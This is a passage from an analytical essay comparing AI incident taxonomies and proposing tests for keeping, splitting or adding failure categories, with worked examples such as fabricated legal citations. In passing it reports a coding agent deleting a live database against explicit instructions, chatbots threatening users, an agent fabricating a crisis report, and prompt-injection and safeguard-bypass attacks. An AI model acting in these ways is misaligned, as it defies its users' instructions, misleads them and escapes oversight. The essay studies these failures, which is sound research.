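These categories suit open-ended generation better than misclassification does, because a coder can apply them without a list of labels or a single correct answer. "Contextual norms" also covers outputs that are true but unacceptable. Of the three lease summaries, the one with the false clause would be a hallucination, and the legalistic one would fail to comply with contextual norms. The incomplete summary is harder to place because it contains no false statement, and the café owner may never find out that it fell short of her expectations. A coder could choose contextual norms, or call the summary misleading and choose hallucination.

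The count for hallucination (56) is much higher than the count for failed commonsense reasoning (2), probably in part because a coder can recognize a hallucination from the false claim alone, whereas identifying a reasoning failure requires judging why the system went wrong. DeepSeek-V3's miscount of the Ds in DEEPSEEK could go in either category. News reports usually quote the claim but include little about the reasoning, so the count of 2 is poor evidence that reasoning failures are rare. Like "misclassification", "hallucination" groups errors that need different repairs.

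None of the 14 names includes misclassification, distributional shift or false positives, but some of the codes still cover these errors. "Failure of safety guardrails" applies when a safety feature fails or creates a new problem. A filter that lets a violation through and a filter that blocks a harmless message could both qualify, so the code would not separate false negatives from false positives. "Contested use" includes false accusations of academic dishonesty. If a university based such an accusation on a detector of AI-written text, the coder would be recording a classifier's false positive as a problem with the use of a generative system.

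### When the system does what the user asked

Suppose someone asks an image generator for a fake nude picture of a classmate and gets a convincing one. The picture belongs to the valid set by the user's standard, and the per-prompt failure rate may be close to zero. An engineer would find no output error to classify. The system didn't confuse one label with another, and it performed the task well, so there is no failure at the task for distributional shift to explain.

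One could judge the output by the developer's policy rather than the user's standard. If the policy forbids such pictures, a system that produces one has missed a harmful request, which is a false negative. This works for a chatbot whose developer has published a policy and trained it to refuse. But in the incidents where Li and colleagues could identify the tool behind fake nude images, its makers had built it on an openly available model such as Stable Diffusion. An app made to produce such images has no policy against them, so by its makers' standard, producing one is not a false negative.

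Even with a policy, the output may not reveal the harm. Hoffmann (2025) points out in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* that a safeguard against writing phishing emails will probably block other emails too, because the model lacks the context to recognize malicious intent. A bank and a fraudster could both request a message asking customers to confirm their details, and the same text would be harmful only if the fraudster used it.

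Judging by the reports, the objection seems to apply to a minority of cases. Li and colleagues coded 13 failures of guardrails and 19 of robustness against adversarial prompting. Even if all 32 had occurred in separate cases of malicious use, 166 other cases of malicious use would have neither code. Some of those may have involved a safeguard failure that journalists didn't mention.

Malicious use also accounts for only part of the gap. If each group total counts an incident once, as seems likely from the figures, 381 of the 499 incidents have no failure in the development and evaluation group, which contains hallucination and the other faults in a system's behaviour. Excluding all 25 incidents with poor training data still leaves at least 356, or 71% of the total. Many of these concern data that developers collected without consent, where the harm may come before any output. Others concern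 undisclosed or unwelcome use, such as replacing human artists with generated pictures, where the pictures themselves may be good.

Failure modes differ greatly by type of output. Text systems were involved in 219 incidents, and hallucination was common among these. For images, audio, video and mixed output, malicious use was the most common failure mode. Categories for output errors are therefore likely to cover a larger share of reported incidents for chatbots than for image generators.

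Li and colleagues argue that generative AI has changed the pattern of harm. They compare their results with those of Velázquez and colleagues, who studied 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds in 2024 and found that most harms were not malicious and fell on the person using the system. Li and colleagues found that malicious use was the most common failure mode and that most of the harm fell on people who had not used the system. The contrast is plausible, but the studies also differed in method, because Velázquez and colleagues used language models to classify the incidents, while Li and colleagues coded theirs by hand.

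Before today's generators existed, people were also misusing systems that had not malfunctioned. Hoffmann describes antisemitic groups that labelled pictures of portable ovens "Jewish baby stroller". Google's image search then ranked those pictures first for that phrase because its engineers had designed it to match the words in a query to the words beside an image.

### Where GMF does not apply

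GMF records technical causes, but Paeth and colleagues, who include both of its creators, acknowledged in 2024 that the AIID also contains incidents in which AI led to harm "without technical failings". Their examples were malicious uses, such as deepfakes, and harms spread across a whole society. They said annotators need not apply GMF to such incidents.

This protects the meaning of the existing causes, since annotators don't have to invent a technical fault for a successful deepfake, but it makes a missing GMF label ambiguous. When Paeth and colleagues wrote, 188 of more than 750 incidents had GMF labels, so a reader who found an incident without one couldn't tell whether annotators had judged it out of scope or had not reached it yet. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that none of these taxonomies covers the full database. A label for "no technical failure found"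 would remove the ambiguity with little extra work.

The causal taxonomy from MIT records whether a human or an AI system caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. A deepfake fraud is then human, intentional and after deployment, so the coder doesn't have to find a fault in the generator. But these fields are coarse, and would give voice cloning, phishing and fake nude images the same codes.

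### CSET's six mechanisms of harm

Hoffmann, a researcher at CSET, separated technical failure from other ways that harm occurs. She derived six mechanisms of harm from more than 200 AIID incidents, then checked them on a random sample of 200.

| Mechanism | How the harm arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer built the system for a harmful purpose | An app that makes fake nude images |
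| AI misuse | A user does harm against the developer's intentions | Hackers use ChatGPT for phishing |
| Attack on an AI system | A cyberattack changes what the system does | Prompts that get past a chatbot's safeguards |
| AI failure | The system errs, malfunctions, degrades or gives biased output | Faulty face recognition leads to a wrongful arrest |
| Failure of human oversight | People working with the system fail to catch a problem | Staff accept a flawed fraud detector's results |
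| Integration harm | The system works as intended but does harm in its setting | Scheduling software gives Starbucks staff unpredictable hours |

Harm by design, misuse and integration harm can all occur without a technical fault, so this taxonomy can classify the incidents that GMF leaves out. But intent is sometimes as hard to establish as a technical cause. In 48 of the 200 sampled incidents, Hoffmann could not tell harm by design from misuse, because the available information did not show whether someone had built a harmful system or abused an ordinary one.

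"AI failure" remains a single category, and at 89 incidents it was the largest in the sample. Hoffmann's examples include COMPAS, a program American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend, which wrongly labelled Black defendants as high risk almost twice as often as white defendants. The confusion matrix describes that error exactly, as a difference between two false positive rates. The same category also contains car accidents, a program in Arkansas that miscalculated disabled people's hours of home care, and generative systems that threatened users. The threats have no equivalent in a confusion matrix.

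This breadth causes few problems for Hoffmann's aim of helping policymakers match each mechanism with the people who could prevent it. Better testing standards would be relevant to every case in the category. But her other main remedy, a procedure for challenging a system's decisions, would help someone who had lost care hours far more than someone in a car crash. A developer trying to prevent a particular failure would need a narrower category.

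The mechanism a coder assigns also depends on which part of the chain of events they look at. Raji and colleagues filed the ETS voice-recognition case under design failures, but Hoffmann uses it to illustrate failed human oversight. Two ETS staff members had to agree before a flagged test became invalid, and they kept confirming results even though the software had flagged 97% of all tests. Both placements are reasonable, because both the software and its reviewers contributed to the failure. Hoffmann allows several mechanisms for one incident, and the "good morning" arrest would probably need two, one for the mistranslation and one for the police.

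### Separate fields for mechanism, control and agency

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes each event using several separate fields instead of assigning it a single cause. It has 487 records of events involving AI agents, which can take actions such as running commands or sending messages. The events became public between 2022 and September 2026. The fields record how the event began, which safeguards were present, how independently the agent acted, whether anyone suffered real harm, and who took the consequential action, a field called "agency".

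In July 2025, a coding agent on the programming platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. Kumar and colleagues coded its autonomy as "semi-autonomous" because it issued several commands without separate approval while working on a user's task. Labeling the incident a "misclassification" would leave out all of these details, even though an engineer would want to check the agent's permissions first.

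The agency field separates 380 records in which the agent acted from 69 in which someone targeted the AI system, 36 in which a person acted on its output, and two in which someone only elicited a response. This distinction would have been useful for incident 72, where police acted on a machine translation.

The separate fields helped Kumar and colleagues find a gap in InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 security tests for agents. Every test begins with an attacker's instruction hidden in the data that a tool returns, but 92 of the paper's records involved no attacker, and 87 of those events did real harm. An agent could pass every test and still delete a database unprompted. A taxonomy that recorded only the kind of bad output would have made this gap much harder to see.

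For 390 of the 487 records, the sources don't show whether a safeguard worked, and the field for the agent's access to tools is "unknown" in every record. Kumar and colleagues entered missing information as unknown instead of guessing, and they left safeguard outcomes out of their statistics. They don't report how well coders agreed, because the second reviewer could see the first reviewer's labels. Their employer sells security products for agents, which they disclose as a conflict of interest.

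The registry's narrow scope also makes its fields easier to define. Kumar and colleagues exclude deepfakes, so much of the malicious use in Li and colleagues' collection would not qualify. They also exclude non-generative classifiers that decide eligibility or rank people, which rules out COMPAS. They draw more on security research, while Li and colleagues draw more on news. Researchers' disclosures and demonstrations supplied 285 of the 487 records, and only five of those involved real harm. Neither collection can show how often each kind of failure occurs.

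### The largest category in RiskNet

RiskNet has a much wider scope. In *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), software searched hundreds of millions of news records in several languages, found 264,776 reports of specific AI incidents, and grouped them into 54,386 incidents. A language model then labelled each incident with categories based on MIT's taxonomy. These were the most frequent of the 25 subcategories:

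| Subcategory | Share |
|---|---|
| Lack of capability or robustness | 19.78% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 18.16% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 11.75% |
| False or misleading information | 11.08% |
| Security vulnerabilities and attacks | 9.09% |
| Compromise of privacy | 5.92% |

"Lack of capability or robustness" comes first by only 1.6 percentage points, and the labels aren't accurate enough to support such a small lead. Zhang and colleagues tested the model with the F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that were right with the share of the right labels it found. The model scored 0.58 out of 1 overall on subcategories, but 0.37 when each subcategory counted equally, so it did particularly badly on some of them. The grouping also tends to split incidents, and produced 476 groups from a test set of 351 known incidents.

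The ranking also depends on how finely the taxonomy divides neighbouring categories. Cyberattacks and fraud both involve intent to harm. If few incidents have both labels, merging the two would give a category of nearly 30%, well ahead of "lack of capability or robustness". Hoffmann's "AI failure" reached 44.5% of her sample partly because it includes misinformation from generative systems, which can go in a separate category in RiskNet.

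A broad category is still useful for some questions. A regulator can count the incidents in which a system performed badly, rather than those in which someone used it to do harm, without knowing whether each system was a classifier or a generator. A broad category also suits the available evidence, since press reports seldom establish why a system failed.

The category seems too broad to explain why an incident happened. In the AIID, it covers both the moon incident and Facebook's Burmese translation error, but collecting more pictures of the moon would not improve Burmese translation. It also overlaps with "false or misleading information", since a chatbot that invents a fact both lacks a capability and misinforms its user. RiskNet avoids a forced choice by allowing an incident to have both labels, but this doesn't make either label more informative about the cause.

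Zhang and colleagues suggest that incidents in the category "Other" may point to risks that the taxonomy doesn't yet capture. A large category for poor performance can also hide new kinds of failure, which are easier to overlook there than in "Other" because the incidents already seem explained.

Better evidence allows much narrower categories. Paul and Nandy had documented root causes, so they could sort their incidents into 23 failure modes according to which connection between components had failed. One of these modes, "hallucination under noisy context", accounts for 8% of the incidents. The label includes a condition as well as a bad output, so an engineer knows to examine the context the model received. Li and colleagues worked from public reports and could seldom have justified a label that specific. Their 56 hallucinations may include several mechanisms that nobody outside the companies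 could tell apart.

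## Tests for keeping, splitting or adding a category

An editor who suspects that "hallucination" covers several mechanisms can keep the category, split it, or add a new one. Developers learn little from a broad category about what to fix. But a new category makes it harder to compare results with older counts, and it gives coders another boundary to disagree about.

### The case for new categories

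The argument for adding categories has three premises:

1. Generative systems fail through mechanisms that classifiers lack.
2. Different mechanisms need different remedies.
3. Coding such failures under an old category loses details that developers need.

Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, reports a failure that supports the first premise. A personal-assistant agent ran scheduled jobs and sent its owner digests. A logging bug saved an error page among the material for a digest, and the language model turned it into an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had never happened. (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models.) Wu calls such failures "fail-plausible" and considers them specific to systems built on language models. A classifier also returns a normal-looking label when it receives a corrupted picture, but a label such as "yellow light" comes with no supporting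 detail. The agent wrote a whole article around its mistake, which made the fault harder for the owner to suspect.

The second premise has exceptions, because one check can catch failures with different causes. Software that looks up every citation in a legal database will catch an invented case whether the model never learned the real one or sampled a wrong token by chance. But the lookup doesn't supply a good citation or make bad ones rarer. A developer needs to know the cause to do either.

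A coder could record lost details outside the category. Paeth and colleagues point out that GMF already stores passages from the press reports along with the annotator's reasons. But the AIID's "Risk Checklists" use GMF labels to retrieve incidents by goal, method or failure, so a detail that exists only in an annotator's notes won't affect that search.

### The case for old categories

Defenders of the old categories can say that the failures share a statistical cause, that stable categories allow comparison over time, and that a short list has fewer overlapping labels.

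The reduction by Kalai and colleagues gives a shared cause for errors that need different repairs, such as invented birthdays and miscounted letters. The different repairs are a good reason to add narrower categories under "misclassification", which can stay as their heading.

Comparison over time is a stronger reason to keep existing categories. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* points out that a technology-based taxonomy from before the transformer would now put most incidents under "other", and that continual revision would break comparability. But a label's meaning can change even when the label doesn't. If coders applied "Generalization Failure" to light detectors in 2021 and to invented court cases in 2026, a rising count might only reflect a looser use of the term. Editors can check for this by having current coders recode a sample of old incidents. They would need the same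 check after revising the categories, so this problem isn't a reason to create new ones.

The evidence on overlapping labels comes from computer security. OWASP, an organisation that publishes lists of software risks, considered 20 candidate entries for its 2026 list of risks in applications built on language models. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) found that three of them overlap: misinformation, weaponized abuse, and bypassing safeguards through images, video or audio. A deepfake video that spreads political falsehoods fits all three. Increasing the number of categories from ten to 20 raises the number of pairs that a coder could confuse from 45 to 190.

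A shorter list would not have removed this overlap, because the three entries describe a falsehood, an intention and a medium. Other entries are easy to confuse because they are closely related. For example, the list separates exposing a chatbot's hidden instructions from overriding them, but attackers often do the first to achieve the second. Every added category therefore needs a boundary that coders can apply.

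Neither argument settles the question for all categories at once. Four tests can help with one category at a time.

### Whether one remedy covers every case

Developers who test a system before release have to decide when a failure is new. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, put an upper limit on the probability that the next output will contain a kind of failure that testing hasn't revealed:

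$$R_t=\Pr[\,\text{fail}(A_{t+1})\cdot\text{unseen}(A_{t+1},H_t)=1\,]$$

Here $A_{t+1}$ is the next output and $H_t$ is the set of failures in the first $t$ tests. The function "fail" equals 1 if the output contains a failure, and "unseen" equals 1 if that failure is of a new kind. In the paper, a developer can identify a new kind by using a fixed taxonomy, by measuring how similar the failure is to earlier ones, or by counting it as new if existing mitigations would not address it.

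The choice affects the result. Suppose 1,000 test conversations contain 12 invented court cases, all different, and no other failures. The Good–Turing estimate, which uses the same idea as the singleton rate for birthdays, divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of tests. If each invented case counts as its own kind, the estimated chance of a new kind in the next conversation is 12 in 1,000, or 1.2%. If the developer has a database lookup that would catch all 12, they form one kind seen 12 times, and the estimate is zero. (The true probability may be higher, which is why Li, Hays and colleagues compute an upper limit. Theirs stays valid even if the developer checks it after every test and stops as soon as it is low enough.)

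Their mathematics also requires that a kind of failure, once seen, never counts as new again. A definition based on mitigations meets this condition only while developers keep the mitigations in place.

An incident editor can borrow the definition and ask whether one remedy would cover everything in a category. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes three failures that could all look like a wrong answer from a language model. In one, nobody checked an invented legal citation. In another, the system retrieved outdated regulations from an old index, and in the third, the provider changed the model without notice. The remedies are a citation check, an updated index and a monitor for changes in output, so a single category for all three would fail the test.

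The test depends on how broadly one defines a remedy. "Have a person check everything" is too broad because it would cover nearly every failure, and "add the missing birthday" is too narrow because it would cover only one. The test is useful when a remedy means a repair that a team makes once and that prevents failures the team hasn't seen yet. In Wu's example, programmers had copied the same error-suppressing code into multiple scripts, and one scanner could find every copy.

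Wu first sorted failures by the job or file that failed, but stopped because the same mechanism kept turning up in unrelated jobs. Bajaj sorts by layer of the system so that each failure reaches the team responsible for it. This makes sense inside one company, but the readers of a public database run different systems with different teams, so sorting by mechanism, as Wu does, is probably more useful to them.

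### Whether misfits keep recurring

Wu also required a class to be split or added when the root causes of two consecutive new incidents matched no existing class. The study covers 22 incidents in one agent system between April and June 2026, all of which went unnoticed for a while as automatic checks reported normal operation. The rule produced five classes: quirks of the operating environment (1 incident and six smaller events), wrong design assumptions (4), errors that some layer swallowed or stripped of useful detail (5), fabrication (4), and skipped operational steps or faulty diagnostic tools (8).

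The rule works best when one new fault causes several incidents in quick succession. If a share $q$ of incidents fits no class and they arrive in random order, the average wait for two misfits in a row is

$$\frac{1+q}{q^2}$$

incidents. When half of all incidents are misfits, that is 6. When a tenth are, it is 110, by which time about 11 misfits have accumulated. Two misfits in a row may also have nothing in common. The editors of a large database would do better to collect misfits and look for groups that share a remedy.

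Wu reports that the five classes stayed the same over the last nine incidents. Even if all nine fitted well, the true misfit rate could still be as high as about 28% at the usual 95% confidence level. The system's two operators, Wu and an AI coding assistant, did the classification themselves, with no independent annotators.

Coders can identify incidents that fit no category only if they have a way to record them. Lambros and Wilson contradict themselves on whether their coders had one. They write that the models' consensus placed 2,394 incidents out of scope, but also that their base classifier never used that label, even for the roughly 38% of checked incidents that belonged there. If the second statement is correct, that classifier put every such incident into some category, so its labels could not have revealed a gap in the list.

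### Whether coders agree

Bajaj reports perfect agreement. The taxonomy has six classes, and Bajaj applied it to 50 incidents. An engineer at Meta then labelled 20 of them from the definitions and incident descriptions alone, and matched Bajaj's label every time. With 21% agreement expected by chance, Cohen's kappa is

$$\kappa=\frac{1.00-0.21}{1-0.21}=1.00$$

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. At the 95% confidence level, 20 matches out of 20 are compatible with a true agreement rate as low as 86%, which would make kappa about 0.82. Bajaj discloses that the only outside annotator had written a paper Bajaj cites. The check also left the class for operational failures untested, because all of that class's examples come from the 14 synthetic composites among the 50 incidents.

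The descriptions may also have revealed the labels. A keyword program reproduced 49 of Bajaj's 50 labels from the titles and descriptions, although Bajaj had developed the keywords on the same incidents. The paper's references also need checking, because four are dated 2025 but have preprint numbers from June or July 2026.

The study by Lambros and Wilson is much larger and less encouraging. Three language models (Qwen 235B, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3) each coded 6,639 incidents against OWASP's 20 entries. Human checks then measured precision, the share of incidents under an entry that really belonged there:

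| Entry | Precision | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection (an attacker's instructions in the model's input) | 93% | A clear definition |
| Cross-modal safety bypass | 44% | Overlaps with misinformation and weaponized abuse |
| Hidden context exposure | 31% | Often occurs together with prompt injection |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses (attacks on the numerical representations used for search) | 13% | Resembles data poisoning |

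Low precision distorts the counts. Suppose the models file 100 incidents under an entry with 13% precision and find half of the incidents that belong there. Then 13 of the 100 are correct, and because those 13 are half of the true total, the true total is 26. Lambros and Wilson used a statistical model to correct for both wrongly filed and missed incidents.

Such a correction needs a reliable answer key, and one person labelled all 1,200 incidents in this one. That reviewer first labelled each incident without seeing the models' votes and disagreed with their consensus 75% of the time, or on about 900 incidents if that rate covers the whole set. The final labels differed from the consensus on only 553. So in roughly 350 cases or more, the reviewer disagreed at first but accepted the models' label after seeing it. Some of those changes surely corrected the reviewer's mistakes, but they also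 mean the key is not fully independent of the models it is used to grade.

All 323 direct precision checks were on security incidents, so the precision of the labels on the 342 incidents from the AIAAIC repository is unknown. In a separate check on 46 incidents collected by another OWASP group, the coding reproduced 26% of the labels. The report's headline kappa of about 0.20 measures agreement between experts' ranking of the risks and a ranking based on incidents, not the accuracy of the labels.

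Paeth and colleagues found that repeated work on definitions, examples and procedures reduced the variation between annotators of CSET's later harm taxonomy. Some variation remained, partly because annotators bring different cultural and personal experience.

Agreement is also easy to get from a useless category. Any two coders would agree to file every incident under "AI problem".

### Whether public reports contain the facts

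A category can pass the other tests and still be unusable because coders lack the facts they need to apply it. Paeth and colleagues distinguish facts that are unavailable to the person writing the report from facts that nobody can recover. A news report seldom describes a model's configuration, though the developer may know it. But logs can be incomplete, corrupted or destroyed. Users also supply much of the text a language model works from, and the company that runs the system may not have kept it. Mandatory reporting would therefore provide only some of the missing facts.

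GMF's labels "known" and "potential" are a better compromise than admitting only categories that press reports can support, which would exclude mechanisms inside the system that journalists can't see. Editors can upgrade or downgrade a label when evidence arrives. But if a category would be "potential" in nearly every incident, its count mostly reflects what annotators expect.

The table applies the four tests to four categories. The entries are judgements based on the evidence so far, and no one has measured coder agreement on these exact categories.

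| Category | One remedy? | Misfits? | Would coders agree? | Facts in public reports? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "False positive" for a content filter | Usually a change of threshold or policy | Few | Probably, given a written policy | Often | Keep |
| "Misclassification" for generated text | No | None, since any false output fits | Probably, for the same reason | Usually | Split |
| "Distributional shift" for a chatbot | No, it depends on what changed | Hard to tell | Doubtful, since definitions vary | Seldom | Mark as "potential", and split where evidence allows |
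| "Fabricated citation" | Mostly a database lookup | None, since "hallucination" covers it | Probably | Yes, if a court has checked | Split off from "hallucination" |

"Misclassification" is so broad that it passes the tests for misfits and agreement, so an editor should first check whether one remedy works for the whole category. If one does, the category can stay. If not, the editor should split it only where reports contain enough detail to tell the parts apart. The editor should add a new category for incidents that recur and fit no existing category.

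### One fabricated citation in four taxonomies

According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 541*, a New York lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca* submitted court cases in 2023 that ChatGPT had invented, and the court found that they did not exist. The table shows four illustrative codings of this incident, which apply a taxonomy's definitions and do not come from a published source.

| Taxonomy | Coding | Status |
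|---|---|---|
| CSET's first taxonomy | Specification | Illustrative |
| GMF | Goal: chatbot (known). Method: transformer (known). Causes: Misinformation Generation Hazard (known), Underfitting (potential) | Illustrative |
| Li, Bickersteth and colleagues | Hallucination and improper use | Published for an incident of this kind |
| *Evaluation Blindness* | Safety and compliance, subclass "hallucinated legal/medical citations" | Published for this incident |

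"Specification" fits because training rewarded plausible text, but the lawyer needed real cases. A coder might prefer "assurance" because nobody caught the error in time, but the lawyer could have looked up the cases. "Underfitting" is a guess based on Kalai and Vempala's suggestion that a model may be too small to store so many titles. The codes of Li, Bickersteth and colleagues include the lawyer's part in the failure, which GMF leaves out.

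Bajaj coded the incident by its consequence. The paper gives the mechanism as "C1 (model hallucination)", but C1 is the class for model drift, in which a model's output shifts without an update that the operator can see. Nothing in Bajaj's account suggests that ChatGPT's output had shifted, so the taxonomy seems to have no class for the mechanism. The two coders agreed perfectly, but both classified this incident by its legal result.

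Bajaj argues that the model "behaved as models do" and that the failure was the missing check between its output and the court. By contrast, the OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Case Law Submitted in California Insurance Lawsuit* (2026) attributes the invented citations in a similar case to a malfunction, though the entry's summary is AI-generated. In that case, lawyers for the insurer State Farm filed citations invented by an AI legal research tool. The recurrence suggests that tools made for lawyers have not removed the problem.

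The most useful coding comes from outside these taxonomies. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of legal decisions about AI-hallucinated content, divides the errors in *Mata v. Avianca* into ten pieces of fabricated case law, one false quotation and seven misrepresentations of case law. (Bajaj mentions six non-existent cases, so the two evidently count differently.) Each kind needs its own check. A search for case names would expose the ten fabrications but miss the other eight errors. To find the false quotation, someone has to compare it with the judgment, and to find a misrepresentation, they have to read and understand the judgment.

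A search for case names would have done worse in a Manchester case from the same year. The AI Incident Database records one invented case name and fictitious excerpts from three real cases, so the search would have exposed only one of the four. By the remedy test, even "fabricated citation" is too broad if coders use it for all of these errors. Court records contain enough detail to separate them.

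### Separate fields for cause and harm

Much of the disagreement over how to classify *Mata v. Avianca* comes from using one label for both cause and harm. With separate fields, a coder could enter "fabricated source" under failure, "misled court" under harm and "no check before filing" under safeguards. Coders would also no longer have to choose between falsehood, intention and medium when classifying a deepfake video.

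*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* defends using several taxonomies at once. Conflicting definitions of an incident cause trouble because they determine who must report what, so regulators eventually have to reconcile them. But taxonomies of cause and harm classify different things, and a database can hold both. Using both gives coders more work and leaves more fields blank. As Paeth and colleagues note, an incident that lasts for years may involve several versions of a system. Even a single field for cause then needs several entries.

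Wu suggests that incident reports should also include how long the failure went unnoticed and who noticed it. People reading the system's output caught about 70% of the failures in that study. Outsiders can sometimes fill in these fields without knowing anything about the model. In the State Farm case, for example, opposing lawyers found the invented citations.

### Mappings between versions

Editors can revise a list and keep old counts comparable if they publish a mapping from each new category to an old one. This is easy when every new category falls entirely inside an old one. If "hallucination" is split into "fabricated source", "false quotation" and "misrepresented source", the old total is the number of incidents with at least one of the three labels. Adding the three counts would be wrong, because an incident with all three labels, such as *Mata v. Avianca*, would count three times.

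OWASP folded four narrow risks into broader entries in its 2026 candidates. Lambros and Wilson added each narrow risk's incident rate to that of its broader entry, which works because each incident has only one label. They could not add experts' votes in the same way, so the broader entry kept the better of its own rank and the narrow risk's.

A new category that draws on two old ones is harder to map back to them. Suppose editors create "fabricated source" and move 30 incidents into it from "Misinformation Generation Hazard" and 10 from "Generalization Failure". To continue the counts for the old categories, they would have to assume that future cases split three to one between them, or have coders apply both the old and new categories to a sample each year. The second method is more reliable, but coders would have to keep using the old definitions.

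### Error types found by clustering

A developer can derive categories from the errors instead of choosing them in advance. *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to describe the main problem in each faulty output without a preset list. The model then assigned each description in turn to an existing type or created a new one. This resembles Wu's procedure, except that a single error that fits no existing type is enough to create a new one.

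The method can find problems that nobody thought to list. In a test with questions about dates, the initial score was 4%, and the largest group contained 29 correct answers that the scoring program had rejected because of their format. After two rounds of prompt changes, the score reached 62%.

Language models describe errors much more reliably than they group them. Chirkova and colleagues annotated 297 faulty outputs from 12 datasets by hand, and the strongest models identified the same problem as the annotators in about two-thirds of them. They compared the groupings using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance. GPT-4o scored 0.73 on synthetic data, made by rewording problems from a known list, but only 0.14 on the real outputs.

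Part of the drop comes from the first step, because the model was grouping its own descriptions, and a third of those did not match the annotators'. The real datasets were also small, and people can reasonably group the same errors differently. For pizza orders, for example, the annotator separated wrong toppings from wrong variables, while the model merged them as "Entity Mislabeling".

Large incident databases are also harder to categorize. When GPT-4o grouped all the synthetic descriptions in one prompt, its score fell from 1 to 0.05 as the number of descriptions rose from 100 to 1,000. The score fell much less when the descriptions were processed one by one. The models also tended to invent problems in correct outputs, so the method needs another way to select faulty outputs first.

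Clustering can also group failures by symptom when the developer needs to know the cause. In one example, the annotator wrote that an answer had stopped early because it reached the length limit, while GPT-4o wrote that the answer was incomplete. Both were right, but only the annotator's description points to the setting that needs changing. In an incident database, clustering is therefore better suited to sorting the incidents under "other" into candidate categories. Editors would still have to check whether the incidents in each category share a remedy.
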